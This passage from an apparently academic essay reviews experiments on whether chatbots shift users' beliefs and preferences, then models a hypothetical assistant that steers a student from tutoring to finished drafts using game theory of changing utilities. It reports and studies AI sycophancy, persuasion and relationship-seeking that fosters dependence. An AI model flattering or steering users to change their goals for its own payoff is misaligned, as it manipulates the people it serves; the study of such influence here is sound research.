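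The neutral group's movement could have come from chance, from answering questions, or from the neutral chatbot. Separating these explanations requires a third group that does not use AI. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation on a larger scale. In that study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days, with or without personalisation. The study found that several changes over the week came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation. Because every participant used a model, the design cannot separate the effects of the AI's advice from the effects of thinking about relationships and filling in surveys for five days.

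For the comparison to work, the no-AI group has to go through everything except the AI. Its members should come from the same pool by the same random draw, answer the same questions on the same dates, and spend the same time on a similar activity, such as working through a study guide. With matched dates, if an exam season ends halfway through, the resulting change in goals will show up in both groups. At the end, both groups should get the same offer of tutoring or drafts. The researcher should also ask about AI use outside the study, because chatbot use among the controls shrinks the measured effect. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of the 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

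The neutral assistant is still necessary because comparing it with the steering assistant isolates the effect of steering, and comparing it with no AI shows whether ordinary use changes preferences. Neutrality is harder to achieve than it sounds. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval.

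### Stated goals, costly choices and beliefs

After the conversation, the researcher asks users what they want and, separately, has them make a choice that has a real consequence and is hidden from the assistant. Comparing their answers with their choices identifies users who were only being agreeable.

Researchers can make such choices less expensive to run by carrying them out for only a few participants. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation. They knew the choice would take effect for a randomly selected 1 per cent of them, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

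Political persuasion shows why support for a cause and willingness to act on it need to be measured separately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition with their own name and email address, while a control group talked to an AI about something non-political. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised support for the petition, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

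Yet the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. But the low correlations are consistent with the finding that a strategy built on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures.

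Real choices show that users mean what they say, but the study also suggests that those choices may change while preferences stay the same. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the effect on attitudes among those who did not. Many of the extra signatures therefore came from people acting on a view they already held.

The researcher needs to test beliefs separately. Before the final choice, the researcher asks each user how likely practice is to raise exam marks and what the teacher expects. After that choice, all groups see the same accurate evidence, answer the questions again and choose again. This separates users who return to tutoring once their beliefs are accurate from those who still want the drafts. The researcher repeats the questions because some users won't believe the correction, and their continued preference for drafts is only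 weak evidence that what they want has changed.

The last step is to take the assistant away, wait, and offer the choice again. Some users will return to tutoring because they had only adapted to that assistant, and others because the conversation's effect has worn off. A gap that remains after a month could still reflect lost practice, so it helps to give everyone a short refresher in essay writing before the final choice.

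### What the experiments have found

Cheng and colleagues provide strong evidence that a chatbot can change beliefs and intentions. In their live experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, people who got the affirming version rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" than those who got the disapproving version, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who got affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who got disapproving ones.

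A single, unchanged utility function can explain all of this. Someone who wants to apologise only when they are at fault will apologise less if they now think they were not at fault. The affirming replies also mentioned the other person less often, so participants may have given that person's feelings less weight, which would be closer to a change of preference. The experiment did not separate this from a change in belief. It also had no group that received neither affirmation nor disapproval, so the 1.03 points could reflect flattery raising people's opinion of themselves, criticism lowering it, or some of each.

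*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute experiment in which 2,302 British adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the first group said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the controls, who had also received some advice. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. About 95 per cent of participants returned for the follow-up, and dropout did not differ between groups, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

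The outcome here is reported behaviour. A person who wants to sleep better and takes the AI's advice to put the phone away has changed their behaviour but still wants the same thing. The 16-point difference also mixes the effect of serious advice with the effect of the topic, since taking up a hobby tip differs from speaking to one's boss. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up.

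Some experiments come closer to measuring preferences by looking at what people want to do again. Kirk and colleagues draw on a distinction in psychology between *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting*, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes can still crave them. Participants in their main trial talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, that gap had shrunk to 4 points, but the gap in wanting had widened. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the trial, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions scored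 5.83 points higher on intending to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their intentions at the start.

That is a change in intention, and it could reflect a change in preference. But the relationship-seeking versions also changed beliefs, with a 4.93-point rise in agreement that AI really is conscious and has feelings. A person who always wanted the company of anything that cares about them, and who now thinks an AI might care, would seek AI companionship even if their utilities had not changed.

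The measure that required participants to give up time provided less support. They could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44 per cent did. Participants said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking versions, but the average difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was not significant. The researchers measured participants' intentions at the end of the month of use, so the result does not show whether those intentions would have lasted without the AI.

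Single conversations had much weaker effects. In a companion trial, 1,506 people talked to the AI once and answered questions a month later. The 1.29-point difference in their intention to seek companionship was not significant. People were not randomly assigned to the two trials, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a modeller should not assume that a *p* measured after 20 sessions also applies after one.

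Shi and colleagues asked about preferences most directly. In two of their experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis, participants rated humans and AI as listeners, chose between them, and then had a five-minute text conversation with a randomly assigned partner. Those assigned the AI became more willing to choose AI, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In a separate study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

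People's choices certainly changed, but learning may account for much of the change. The researchers measured beliefs separately, and across the experiments people expected a human to be more supportive than an AI (by 0.43 standard deviations) and also more judgmental (by 0.71). Those two beliefs were the best predictors of whom they chose. Five minutes with a kind chatbot is good evidence about how kind chatbots are. Someone who always wanted the most supportive listener available, and who has just found out that an AI is better at it than they thought, will choose AI more often.

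Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed Americans for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. By the end, users of a sycophantic AI were almost as likely to go to it for personal advice as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Learning about the AI is a better explanation for the advice-seeking than for the drop in satisfaction. The drop could mean that people now hold their friends to a different standard, or that they see their friends less or treat them differently.

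Some effects of talking to an AI vanish within minutes. Rahman and colleagues asked 200 Americans to advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything, while a control group read fixed considerations written by the same models. Straight afterwards, those who had talked to a model put more weight on personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones than the control group did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. One task later, with no AI involved, the differences were close to zero. A person's values normally change over years, so the conversation had probably changed which values were on people's minds rather than the values themselves. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues cite work by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot instructed to shift moral judgements shifted them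 for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

A temporary change in preferences still matters in a game if the user has to act while it lasts. For example, someone might put more weight on their career for only ten minutes but resign during that time, and the resignation stands after their old preferences return.

### What transcripts can add

Experiments use paid volunteers who know that researchers are watching. Logs of real conversations avoid that problem but lack a control group. The largest such analysis is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of harm: false beliefs, value judgements that are not the user's own, and actions that conflict with the user's values. They found signs that users had formed or acted on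 false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They detected no case in which a user had adopted a value judgement that was not their own.

That zero is weak evidence that AI doesn't change users' values. The classifiers relied on signs such as regret, as when users said "it wasn't me" about messages the AI had drafted. People who feel this regret still hold the values they had before the conversation, and what they did conflicts with those values. A user whose preferences had changed completely would feel no regret, so their transcript would look like a satisfied user's. Sharma and colleagues call their figures a likely lower bound, partly because people who later regret something may never return to say so. They also analysed conversations one at a time, but a change in preferences might only show up over months.

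Experimenters can still use logs to decide where to look. The potential for these harms appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1 per cent of those about software development. But experimenters cannot get *p* from logs, because nobody knows what the same users would have wanted without the AI. They cannot get it from simulated users either. Simulated users are useful for testing a design that would be unsafe to try on people, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations become unrealistic over long periods, and a change in a simulated user's preferences is only a language model's prediction of how people behave.

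### From switches to *p*

Suppose a researcher recruits 200 students who all choose tutoring at baseline. Half get an assistant that steers and half get a neutral one. The table shows how many chose finished drafts at three later points. All the figures are invented.

| When students chose | Steered (of 100) | Neutral (of 100) | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 40 | 12 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.40 |
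| After evidence that practice works | 30 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Four weeks after losing the assistant | 18 | 12 | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.16 |

If *s* is the share of steered students who switch, *c* the share of controls, and *n* the number in each group, the estimate is *s* − *c* and its standard error is

√[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *c*(1 − *c*)/*n*].

In the second row, the standard error is √(0.0021 + 0.0009), or about 0.055. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.09 to 0.31.

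The second row is the right one for the essay game, so the estimate of *p* is 0.20. The first row includes students who switched because they believed something false, so it better predicts how many users will take the drafts if nobody corrects them, but it overstates how many want something new. The third row would suit a game in which the user decides a month later. Its interval includes zero, and the researcher would need about 550 students per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.06.

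Suppose a third group of 100 students used no AI, and 10 of them also chose drafts at the second point. Then the 10 switches in the neutral assistant's group look like ordinary drift, and there is no sign that the assistant changed anyone's preferences.

Interpreting 0.20 as *p* requires several assumptions. The groups must remain comparable, and dropout can make them differ. If 20 of the 100 steered students had quit, and 30 of the remaining 80 had chosen drafts, the share among all 100 could lie between 30 and 50 per cent, depending on what those who quit would have chosen. The tests for beliefs, skills and politeness must also have worked, so that any remaining difference in choices reflects a difference in how students rank the outcomes. Finally, students must not influence one another across groups, for example by passing on the assistant's arguments.

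Steering must also never discourage anyone from switching. Suppose it persuades 25 students to switch who would otherwise have kept their goal, but annoys 5 who would otherwise have switched into staying with tutoring. The steered group still has 30 switches and the difference is still 0.20, although steering caused 25 students to switch. This cannot be seen from the totals, because nobody observes the same student both with and without steering.

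The value of *p* also depends on which students it describes. Ten per cent of students would have switched anyway, and steering could not change the outcome for them. If drift and steering act independently, the share of steered students who switch is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. Setting 0.30 equal to 0.10 + 0.90*p* gives a *p* of about 0.22, which is the chance that steering changes a student who would otherwise have kept the goal. A modeller should use this value in a game that includes drift. In a game without drift, such as the essay game, a modeller can use 0.20, the extra switching that steering causes.

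Finally, the students and the steering in the experiment must resemble those in the game. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately relationship-seeking models raised the demand for AI companionship most, and that the most intense version raised it less. A *p* measured with mild praise may therefore be too low or too high for an assistant that praises its drafts in every sentence. Engagement may also differ, because a student at home can close the window as soon as the assistant annoys them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to stay in the conversation, and they caution that such engagement may be hard to get outside a paid survey.

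## Solving a game in which a player's utilities change

The invented experiment in the previous section gave a *p* of about 0.2. The method is easier to learn with *p* = 1, so we assume for now that steering always changes the user's utility for keeping from 3 to 1 and for switching from 0 to 4.

The table of strategies used to solve the fixed-utility game no longer works, so the modeller has to go back to the game tree. If the user consults and then switches after steering, the table needs one payoff for the user, but there are two candidates, 0 and 4. Averaging them would be meaningless because they come from two utility functions with arbitrary scales.

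### One self for each decision

To solve the tree, the modeller splits each player into selves, gives each self a utility function over the outcomes, states what each self foresees, and chooses a *solution concept*, a rule for deciding which sets of strategies count as solutions.

The user in the essay game has three selves. The starting self decides whether to consult, the unsteered self decides what to do after a neutral answer, and the steered self decides what to do after steering. The assistant moves only once, so it has one self. A dash marks an outcome that a self can no longer reach when its turn comes.

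| Outcome | Starting self | Unsteered self | Steered self | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 2 | – | – | 0 |
| Consult, neutral, keep | 3 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Consult, neutral, switch | 0 | 0 | – | 5 |
| Consult, steer, keep | 3 | – | 1 | 1.5 |
| Consult, steer, switch | 0 | – | 4 | 4.5 |

A modeller could instead merge the two later selves into one "user after an hour", whose utility function covers all four outcomes that follow a consultation. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler prove that this choice makes no difference to the solution concept they propose.

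The utilities alone don't determine what happens. The starting self's decision also depends on whether it knows what the steered self will want.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed planning

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studied a consumer who gives less weight to more distant pleasures. Such a consumer will usually abandon the plan that looked best at the start, even if nothing unexpected happens.

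Suppose a student gives effort and benefits a weight of 1 if they occur today, 0.5 if they occur tomorrow and 0.4 if they occur the day after. Practising on Tuesday takes 10 units of effort and brings a benefit of 15 on Wednesday. On Monday, the effort counts as 5 and the benefit as 6, so the student plans to practise. On Tuesday, the effort counts as 10 and the benefit as 7.5, so the student doesn't practise. Strotz showed that people are guaranteed to stick to their plans only if the weights fall by the same proportion in every period, as with 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

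A person who doesn't notice this problem keeps making plans and breaking them. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift, and later economists use *naive* or *myopic*. A person who does notice can respond in two ways. One is *precommitment*, removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took his own salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although this meant giving up interest. The other is *consistent planning*, now usually called *sophisticated* choice, which means picking "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz thought people don't precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they value keeping their options open.

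The student's preferences change only because time passes. Peter Hammond extended the analysis in 1976 to preference reversals with any cause, as Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. In Hammond's example, a person deciding whether to start taking a drug would most like to take it for a while and then stop, would next prefer to refuse it, and would least like to become an addict. But anyone who starts will come to prefer addiction to stopping. The naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict, while the sophisticated chooser foresees that they wouldn't stop and refuses the drug.

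The philosopher Edward McClennen added a *resolute* chooser, who starts and then stops because of an earlier resolution to do so.

The starting self in the essay game ranks its options in the same order: consult and keep, then work alone, then consult and switch. But here the assistant decides whether the user's preferences change, so the user must also predict the assistant's move.

A naive user expects to keep the same goal whatever the assistant does. If that were true, the assistant would get 1.5 from steering and 2 from a neutral answer, so the user expects a neutral answer and consults. But the assistant knows that steering works, so it steers, the user switches, and the assistant gets 4.5. The user gets 0 under the starting utilities and 4 under the changed ones.

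A sophisticated user works back from the end. The steered self would switch, for a utility of 4 rather than 1, and the unsteered self would keep, for a utility of 3 rather than 0. The assistant would steer, because it would get 4.5 by steering and 2 by answering neutrally. Consulting is therefore worth 0 to the starting self and working alone is worth 2, so the user works alone. The user gets 2 and the assistant gets 0.

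Both players would have done better under the fixed-utility solution, in which they get 3 and 2. The assistant's power to steer the user lowers its own payoff by 2, because a user who foresees the steering won't consult the assistant. A mere promise to answer neutrally wouldn't help, because the assistant would gain by breaking it as soon as the user consulted.

A committed user can do better with a lock that blocks finished drafts. If the assistant can see the lock, it has no reason to steer, so it answers neutrally and the payoffs are 3 and 2. The starting self would give up to 1 unit of utility for this lock. If the assistant can't see the lock and steers anyway, the user still has to keep the goal, which gives the starting self 3 and the steered self 1 instead of 4.

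| User | What happens | User's payoff, starting utilities | User's payoff, changed utilities | Assistant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Consult, steer, switch | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Sophisticated | Work alone | 2 | – | 0 |
| Committed, with a visible lock | Consult, neutral, keep | 3 | – | 2 |

The lock is an extra move that the modeller has to add to the game tree. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler note that Odysseus escaped the sirens by changing the rules of the game in this way, and they deliberately leave such inventions out. Resolute choice is harder to model because it needs no lock. If a steered self keeps the goal because it is loyal to an earlier resolution, then either its utilities differ from those in the table or it isn't acting on its utilities at all.

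A modeller can try to find out whether users are naive from how they rank sets of options, which is how Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) infer people's expectations in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*. For example, users might rank three apps: one that only tutors, one that only writes drafts, and one that does both. A user who prefers the tutoring app to the combined one, and thinks the combined one no better than the drafting app, expects to give in and take the drafts. A naive user rates the combined app as highly as the tutoring app, and then takes the drafts. A user whose preferences won't change also rates those two apps equally, but keeps using the tutor.

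### Treating every self as a separate player

Sophisticated planning is easy when each self sees every earlier move and has a single best choice. In other games, what one self should do can depend on what a later self will do, and vice versa. In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated the self in each decision period as a separate player and looked for a Nash equilibrium among them. This game is called the *agent form*, and an *agent-form equilibrium* is a plan from which no self can gain by changing only its own choice.

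The sophisticated solution of the essay game is an agent-form equilibrium, but so are some plans that make little sense for one person. In the version with fixed utilities, where every self gets 3 for keeping and 0 for switching, one such plan is to work alone, but to switch if the user ever consults. The starting self expects 0 from consulting, so it works alone. The two later selves never get to move, so neither can gain by changing its part of the plan. The plan is therefore an agent-form equilibrium, even though all three selves would rather consult and keep.

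The essay *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* illustrates the same trap with a man called Dean, who wants to be hard-working but stays up late every night. An early night would help him work the next day, but he doesn't trust his later selves to use it. In the essay's formal model, successive selves can settle into a pattern that is bad for all of them, even though they share one reward function and predict each other correctly.

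Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler object that agent-form equilibrium guards only against a change of strategy by one self, although the selves of one person can easily coordinate because they are the same individual. For example, a user can decide in the morning both to consult the AI and to keep the goal in the afternoon.

Rejecting every plan that some group of selves could improve on together would be too strict. Sometimes no plan would survive, and the rule would reject some plans because of group deviations that a member of the group would not carry out. When utilities change, for example, the starting self would like to consult and have the steered self keep the goal. The steered self would ignore that instruction, so the possibility of giving it is no reason to reject working alone.

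### Credible deviations and credible equilibria

The solution concept that Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler propose takes account only of deviations that the later selves would carry out. Let *s* be a plan for every self of every player. One self considers a deviation, in which it may change its own choice and give new instructions to some later selves of the same player. Call the resulting plan *s*′. The deviation is *credible* if it meets three conditions:

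1. Gain: the self that starts the deviation strictly prefers *s*′ to *s*.
2. Compliance: every other self with new instructions strictly prefers, when its turn comes, to follow them rather than its old ones, given that everyone else follows *s*′.
3. Stability: no later self of the same player can start a credible deviation from *s*′.

A *credible equilibrium* is a plan from which no self of any player can start a credible deviation.

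The definition of a credible deviation is recursive rather than circular, because its stability condition applies the term "credible" only to deviations by selves that move later. No self moves after the last one, so a deviation by the last self is credible whenever that self gains from it. Once we know which deviations by the last self are credible, we can check the self before it, and so on back to the first, as in backward induction.

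In the fixed-utility game, the definition rules out the plan based on distrust. If the assistant would answer neutrally, the starting self can deviate by consulting and instructing the unsteered self to keep, which gives the starting self 3 instead of 2. The unsteered self complies because it gets 3 from keeping and 0 from switching. No later self wants to change anything. The deviation is therefore credible, so the distrustful plan isn't a credible equilibrium.

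When utilities change and the assistant steers, the starting self would have to instruct the steered self to keep. The starting self would again gain, but the steered self would get 1 by complying and 4 by refusing, so it would refuse. The deviation therefore fails, and working alone survives.

Whether a self complies depends on the options it has when it moves, not on what it would have received under the original plan. In one of the paper's examples, the later self gets 7 if the earlier self sticks to the original plan. The earlier self deviates, and the later self can then choose between 4 and 5. It takes the 5, as instructed, even though the deviation has left it 2 worse off.

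### What the theorems establish

If each player's selves all have the same utility function, the credible equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their payoff by changing their plan, so no self can meet the gain condition. If the players' plans aren't a Nash equilibrium, some player has a better plan, and keeping only the changes in it that some self strictly wants to make when its turn comes gives a credible deviation.

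It also includes every *perfect equilibrium* of the agent form. Reinhard Selten introduced perfect equilibrium in 1975 to deal with choices at points in the game that play never reaches. His definition uses a modified game in which every self makes each of its available choices with at least some small probability, as if by mistake. A plan is perfect if Nash equilibria of the modified game approach it as the probability of mistakes shrinks towards zero.

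Perfect equilibria are credible. If one allowed a credible deviation, the last self whose choice changed would strictly prefer its new choice, and sufficiently rare mistakes by the others wouldn't reverse that preference. Because these mistakes mean that play sometimes reaches this self, it would also want to make the new choice in the game with mistakes. The original plan therefore couldn't have come from an equilibrium of that game.

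Selten had already proved that a perfect equilibrium always exists in finite games where players remember their own past moves and what they knew. It follows that a credible equilibrium always exists in such games, however the players' utilities change, though it may require players to randomise.

Some credible equilibria contain odd plans for selves that never move. In the essay game with certain steering, suppose the user works alone but plans to keep the goal if steering occurs, and the assistant plans to steer. If the starting self believed the steered self would follow this plan, it would consult and expect a payoff of 3, so these plans are not an agent-form equilibrium. They are still a credible equilibrium, because the steered self would break the plan if it got to move, so the starting self's deviation to consulting fails the stability condition.

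The oddity matters little if the modeller only wants to know what happens. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler prove that for every credible equilibrium, there is a credible equilibrium that produces the same paths and is also an agent-form equilibrium. In the essay game, we can change the steered self's plan from keeping to switching. The user still works alone, and now no single self can gain by changing its choice.

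### The couple who save for a car

Changing utilities can make a good outcome possible, although they prevented one in the essay game. In an example from Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler, a wife and husband can save for a car or spend their money. If both save throughout, they can afford a high-quality car. The wife can make a small purchase without her husband noticing, but then they can afford a low-quality car at best. She likes the two cars equally, while he strongly prefers the high-quality one and would rather spend the money than buy the low-quality one.

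The wife's purchase also changes what she wants. If she buys an expensive ring, she will want a necklace to match.

If the couple don't randomise, they never get a car. If both planned to save, the wife would make the small purchase. Her husband would expect this and spend his share. In the credible equilibrium that remains, both spend, which gives a payoff of 3 to the wife's first self and 4 to the husband.

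In another credible equilibrium, the wife's first self saves with probability 2/3, the husband saves with probability 1/2, and the wife's later self spends if the first self has made the small purchase. The couple then buy the high-quality car with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The wife's first self still gets 3 on average and the husband still gets 4, so neither is better off than when both always spend.

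If the wife's later self had the same utilities as her first self, spending at every stage would be the only equilibrium. The difference probably arises because a wife who knows that one purchase will lead to another has more reason to resist the first.

### A second solution to the essay game

The essay game with certain steering also has a credible equilibrium in which the user consults. In this equilibrium, the user plans to consult and to keep the goal whatever the assistant does, and the assistant plans to answer neutrally. The payoffs are 3 and 2.

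No self has a credible deviation. The starting self and the unsteered self each get 3, their highest possible payoff. Because the user's plan is to keep, the assistant would get 1.5 by steering, so it prefers the 2 it gets from answering neutrally. The steered self would much rather switch than keep, but it never moves because the assistant doesn't steer. Changing its part of the plan would therefore change nobody's payoff, which fails the gain condition.

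This solution depends on a promise that the user wouldn't keep. The assistant refrains from steering because it expects the user's steered self to accept 1 when it could have 4. The word "credible" in "credible equilibrium" applies to deviations, and doesn't guarantee that players would carry out their plans at points that play never reaches. Credible equilibrium has this weakness because it generalises Nash equilibrium, which has the same problem, as with the monopolist who threatens a price war.

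Agent-form perfection removes this solution. Suppose every self makes the choice it doesn't intend 1 per cent of the time. The assistant then steers at least occasionally, so the steered self sometimes gets to move, and it switches as often as it can. The assistant's expected payoff is 0.99 × 4.5 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 4.47 from steering and 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 5 = 2.03 from a neutral answer, so it steers as often as it can. The starting self expects about 0.06 from consulting and 2 from working alone, so the user works alone. As mistakes become rarer, the players' behaviour approaches the sophisticated solution.

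For chatbots, the perfect solution is usually the better prediction. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so some users will probably be steered even if the developer intends neutrality. A developer who sees how those users respond will learn that they switch. The solution in which the user consults the chatbot requires that nobody ever discovers that steered users switch.

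Working back from the end of the game would have ruled out the same plan, because every player in the essay game sees all earlier moves. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler show that when some moves are hidden, even a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the agent form may not be credible. Perfection is the safer test in those games.

### Knowledge, indifference and memory

All these results assume that the utilities of every self are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler argue that this assumption loses no generality, because a modeller can represent a player's uncertainty as a chance move that selects the later utilities. A user who thinks steering might work can then plan for both possibilities.

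That reply doesn't cover a naive user, who hasn't considered the possibility. No credible equilibrium of the tree with changing utilities describes the naive user's path, in which the user consults, the assistant steers and the user switches. To predict it, we had to solve two trees, one with the utilities the user expected and one with the utilities the assistant knew. If the assistant had also been unaware that steering works, it would have answered neutrally, and the naive user would have got 3. The modeller therefore needs to know what each side expects. A developer with records of many conversations may well know more than users do about how users' preferences change.

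Another assumption is that selves don't cooperate when they are indifferent. In one of the paper's examples, an earlier and a later self both get 1 under the original plan. If the earlier self deviates, the later self gets 4 whatever it does, while the earlier self gets 2 if the later self cooperates and 0 if it doesn't. Both could gain from the deviation, but the later self gains nothing by cooperating, so the deviation isn't credible and both still get 1.

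This seems harsh for selves of the same person. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler suggest that a promise to oneself may matter more than a promise to others, and they consider dropping the compliance condition, so that indifferent selves would follow instructions. The resulting "optimistic" equilibria also match Nash equilibria when utilities are fixed, but some games have no such equilibrium. In a further variant, an indifferent self cooperates out of gratitude, but only if the deviation has made it better off. This variant requires the modeller to specify how the later self values paths on which it never exists, for example how a person who has taken a music course values never having taken it.

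The original definition also requires players to remember their own past moves and what they knew when they made them. This is a strong assumption for someone who returns to a chatbot after a month. Without it, an earlier self could tell a later self to cooperate and then secretly do something else. The requirement also makes the definition hard to extend to a company or state whose departments act as its selves, since one department may not know what another has done. Paula Corcho and Ferreira extended the concept to infinite games and games without perfect memory in 1998.

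Gul and Pesendorfer show that consistent planning, too, may be ill-defined when the set of options is infinite. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler describe a similar difficulty in a finite game, where a self wants to make one probability as small as possible. It can't choose zero, because a later self would then be indifferent and stop cooperating. But for any positive probability it chooses, a smaller one would be better, so there is no best credible deviation.

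### Spohn's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn doubts that any model of this general kind can determine what it is rational to do. His paper *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* groups together the approaches of Strotz, Hammond, Peleg and Yaari, and McClennen, all of which assign each decision point in a tree its own probabilities and utilities. The model of Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler has the same form. Spohn argues that two situations can have identical trees and still call for different decisions.

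In one of his stories, a person reads a travel agency's beautiful brochure in the evening and longs for a €3,000 trip. The person can firmly resolve to book it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether the excitement lasts. In the other, a tourist who doesn't want to buy anything is about to walk down a street full of hawkers. The tourist can ignore the hawkers, or listen to them and risk changing their mind.

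Spohn gives both stories the same numbers. The person's present favourite is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 0. Protecting the present preference guarantees 1. Leaving it open gives an even chance that the preference will reverse, so by present utilities it is worth 0.5. A sophisticated planner therefore protects the preference in both stories. Spohn thinks it is reasonable to protect it by ignoring the hawkers, but also reasonable to leave it open by sleeping on the trip, though he doesn't claim that either choice is objectively right. He suggests that the tree leaves out whether the person regards the later self as better placed to decide, as they might after a night's sleep, or worse placed, as they might after listening to a persistent salesman.

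He has a similar pair of stories about beliefs. A patient has an even chance of having a disease and can take a costless test before deciding on treatment. A traveller knows that a train is equally likely to leave at 8 or 11, and can write both times down or risk forgetting one of them overnight. Treating a sick patient is worth 2, as is not treating a healthy one. Treating a healthy patient is worth −2, and not treating a sick one is worth −10. For the traveller, catching the train without a wait is worth 2, waiting three hours is worth −2 and missing the train is worth −10. Taking the test or forgetting a time would make the person certain of one possibility, with a 50 per cent chance of each. Clearly the patient should take the test and the traveller should write down the times, but Spohn represents both stories with the same tree.

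Assigning probabilities more carefully can distinguish these two cases. A patient who becomes certain after the test is right, so the test raises the patient's expected payoff from 0 to 1. A traveller who forgets one of the times becomes certain of the other whether or not it is correct. If we include this in the tree, failing to write the times down lowers the expected payoff from 0 to −1. The two trees then differ, and each gives the sensible answer.

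A more detailed game tree can also model the brochure example. Suppose the reader values a trip they would still want in the morning at 1, a trip they would no longer want at −0.5, and staying at home at 0. If each preference is equally likely, deciding now to book is worth 0.25. Waiting until morning to decide is worth 0.5, because the reader then books only if they still want the trip. The tourist's utilities can stay as they were, because the tourist does not want to be guided by whatever the hawkers might talk them into.

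Spohn concedes that such refinements may work for his examples, but he expects that someone could then construct new pairs, and that the contest between refinements and counterexamples would be hard to settle. His objection also survives in another form. The finer tree yields good advice about the brochure only because we had already decided, on grounds not found in the original tree, that the reader should trust the morning self, and chose the numbers accordingly.

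The same is true of the essay game. Its utilities could describe either an assistant that flatters a learner into giving up or a frank tutor who helps a student realise that they don't want to be a writer. In both cases, the sophisticated solution is to stay away. The student should give the resulting switch a higher utility from the start if they would welcome the tutor's influence, but not if they fear flattery. A modeller who only wants to predict what people will do needs only to measure their actual utilities. Someone who wants to advise the student must first decide which of the student's selves to trust, which can't be determined by solving the game.

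## Nested games, in which one game sets the payoffs of another

So far, we have assumed that the assistant in the essay game earns 2 when a neutral answer leaves the user's goal unchanged and 4.5 when steering makes the user switch. In practice, a developer decides what to reward when it trains an assistant, and its best choice depends on how users and rival developers will respond. The developer is therefore playing its own game, and its move in that game sets the assistant's payoffs in the conversation.

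A *nested game* is a game whose payoffs depend at least partly on play in another game. The term covers two kinds of model. In *games in multiple arenas*, a player with fixed preferences plays several games at once, while an observer watches only one of them. In *two-level models*, an outer game or process selects the utility functions that players use in an inner game. In both, a player's choices can suggest that their preferences have changed, but only a two-level model can represent an actual change in preferences.

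### An arena that the observer doesn't see

Tsebelis (1990), in *Nested Games and Rationality*, examines political choices that look like mistakes. He argues that a choice that looks bad in the *principal arena*, the game the observer is watching, may be the best one available once we count its effects on the player's other games.

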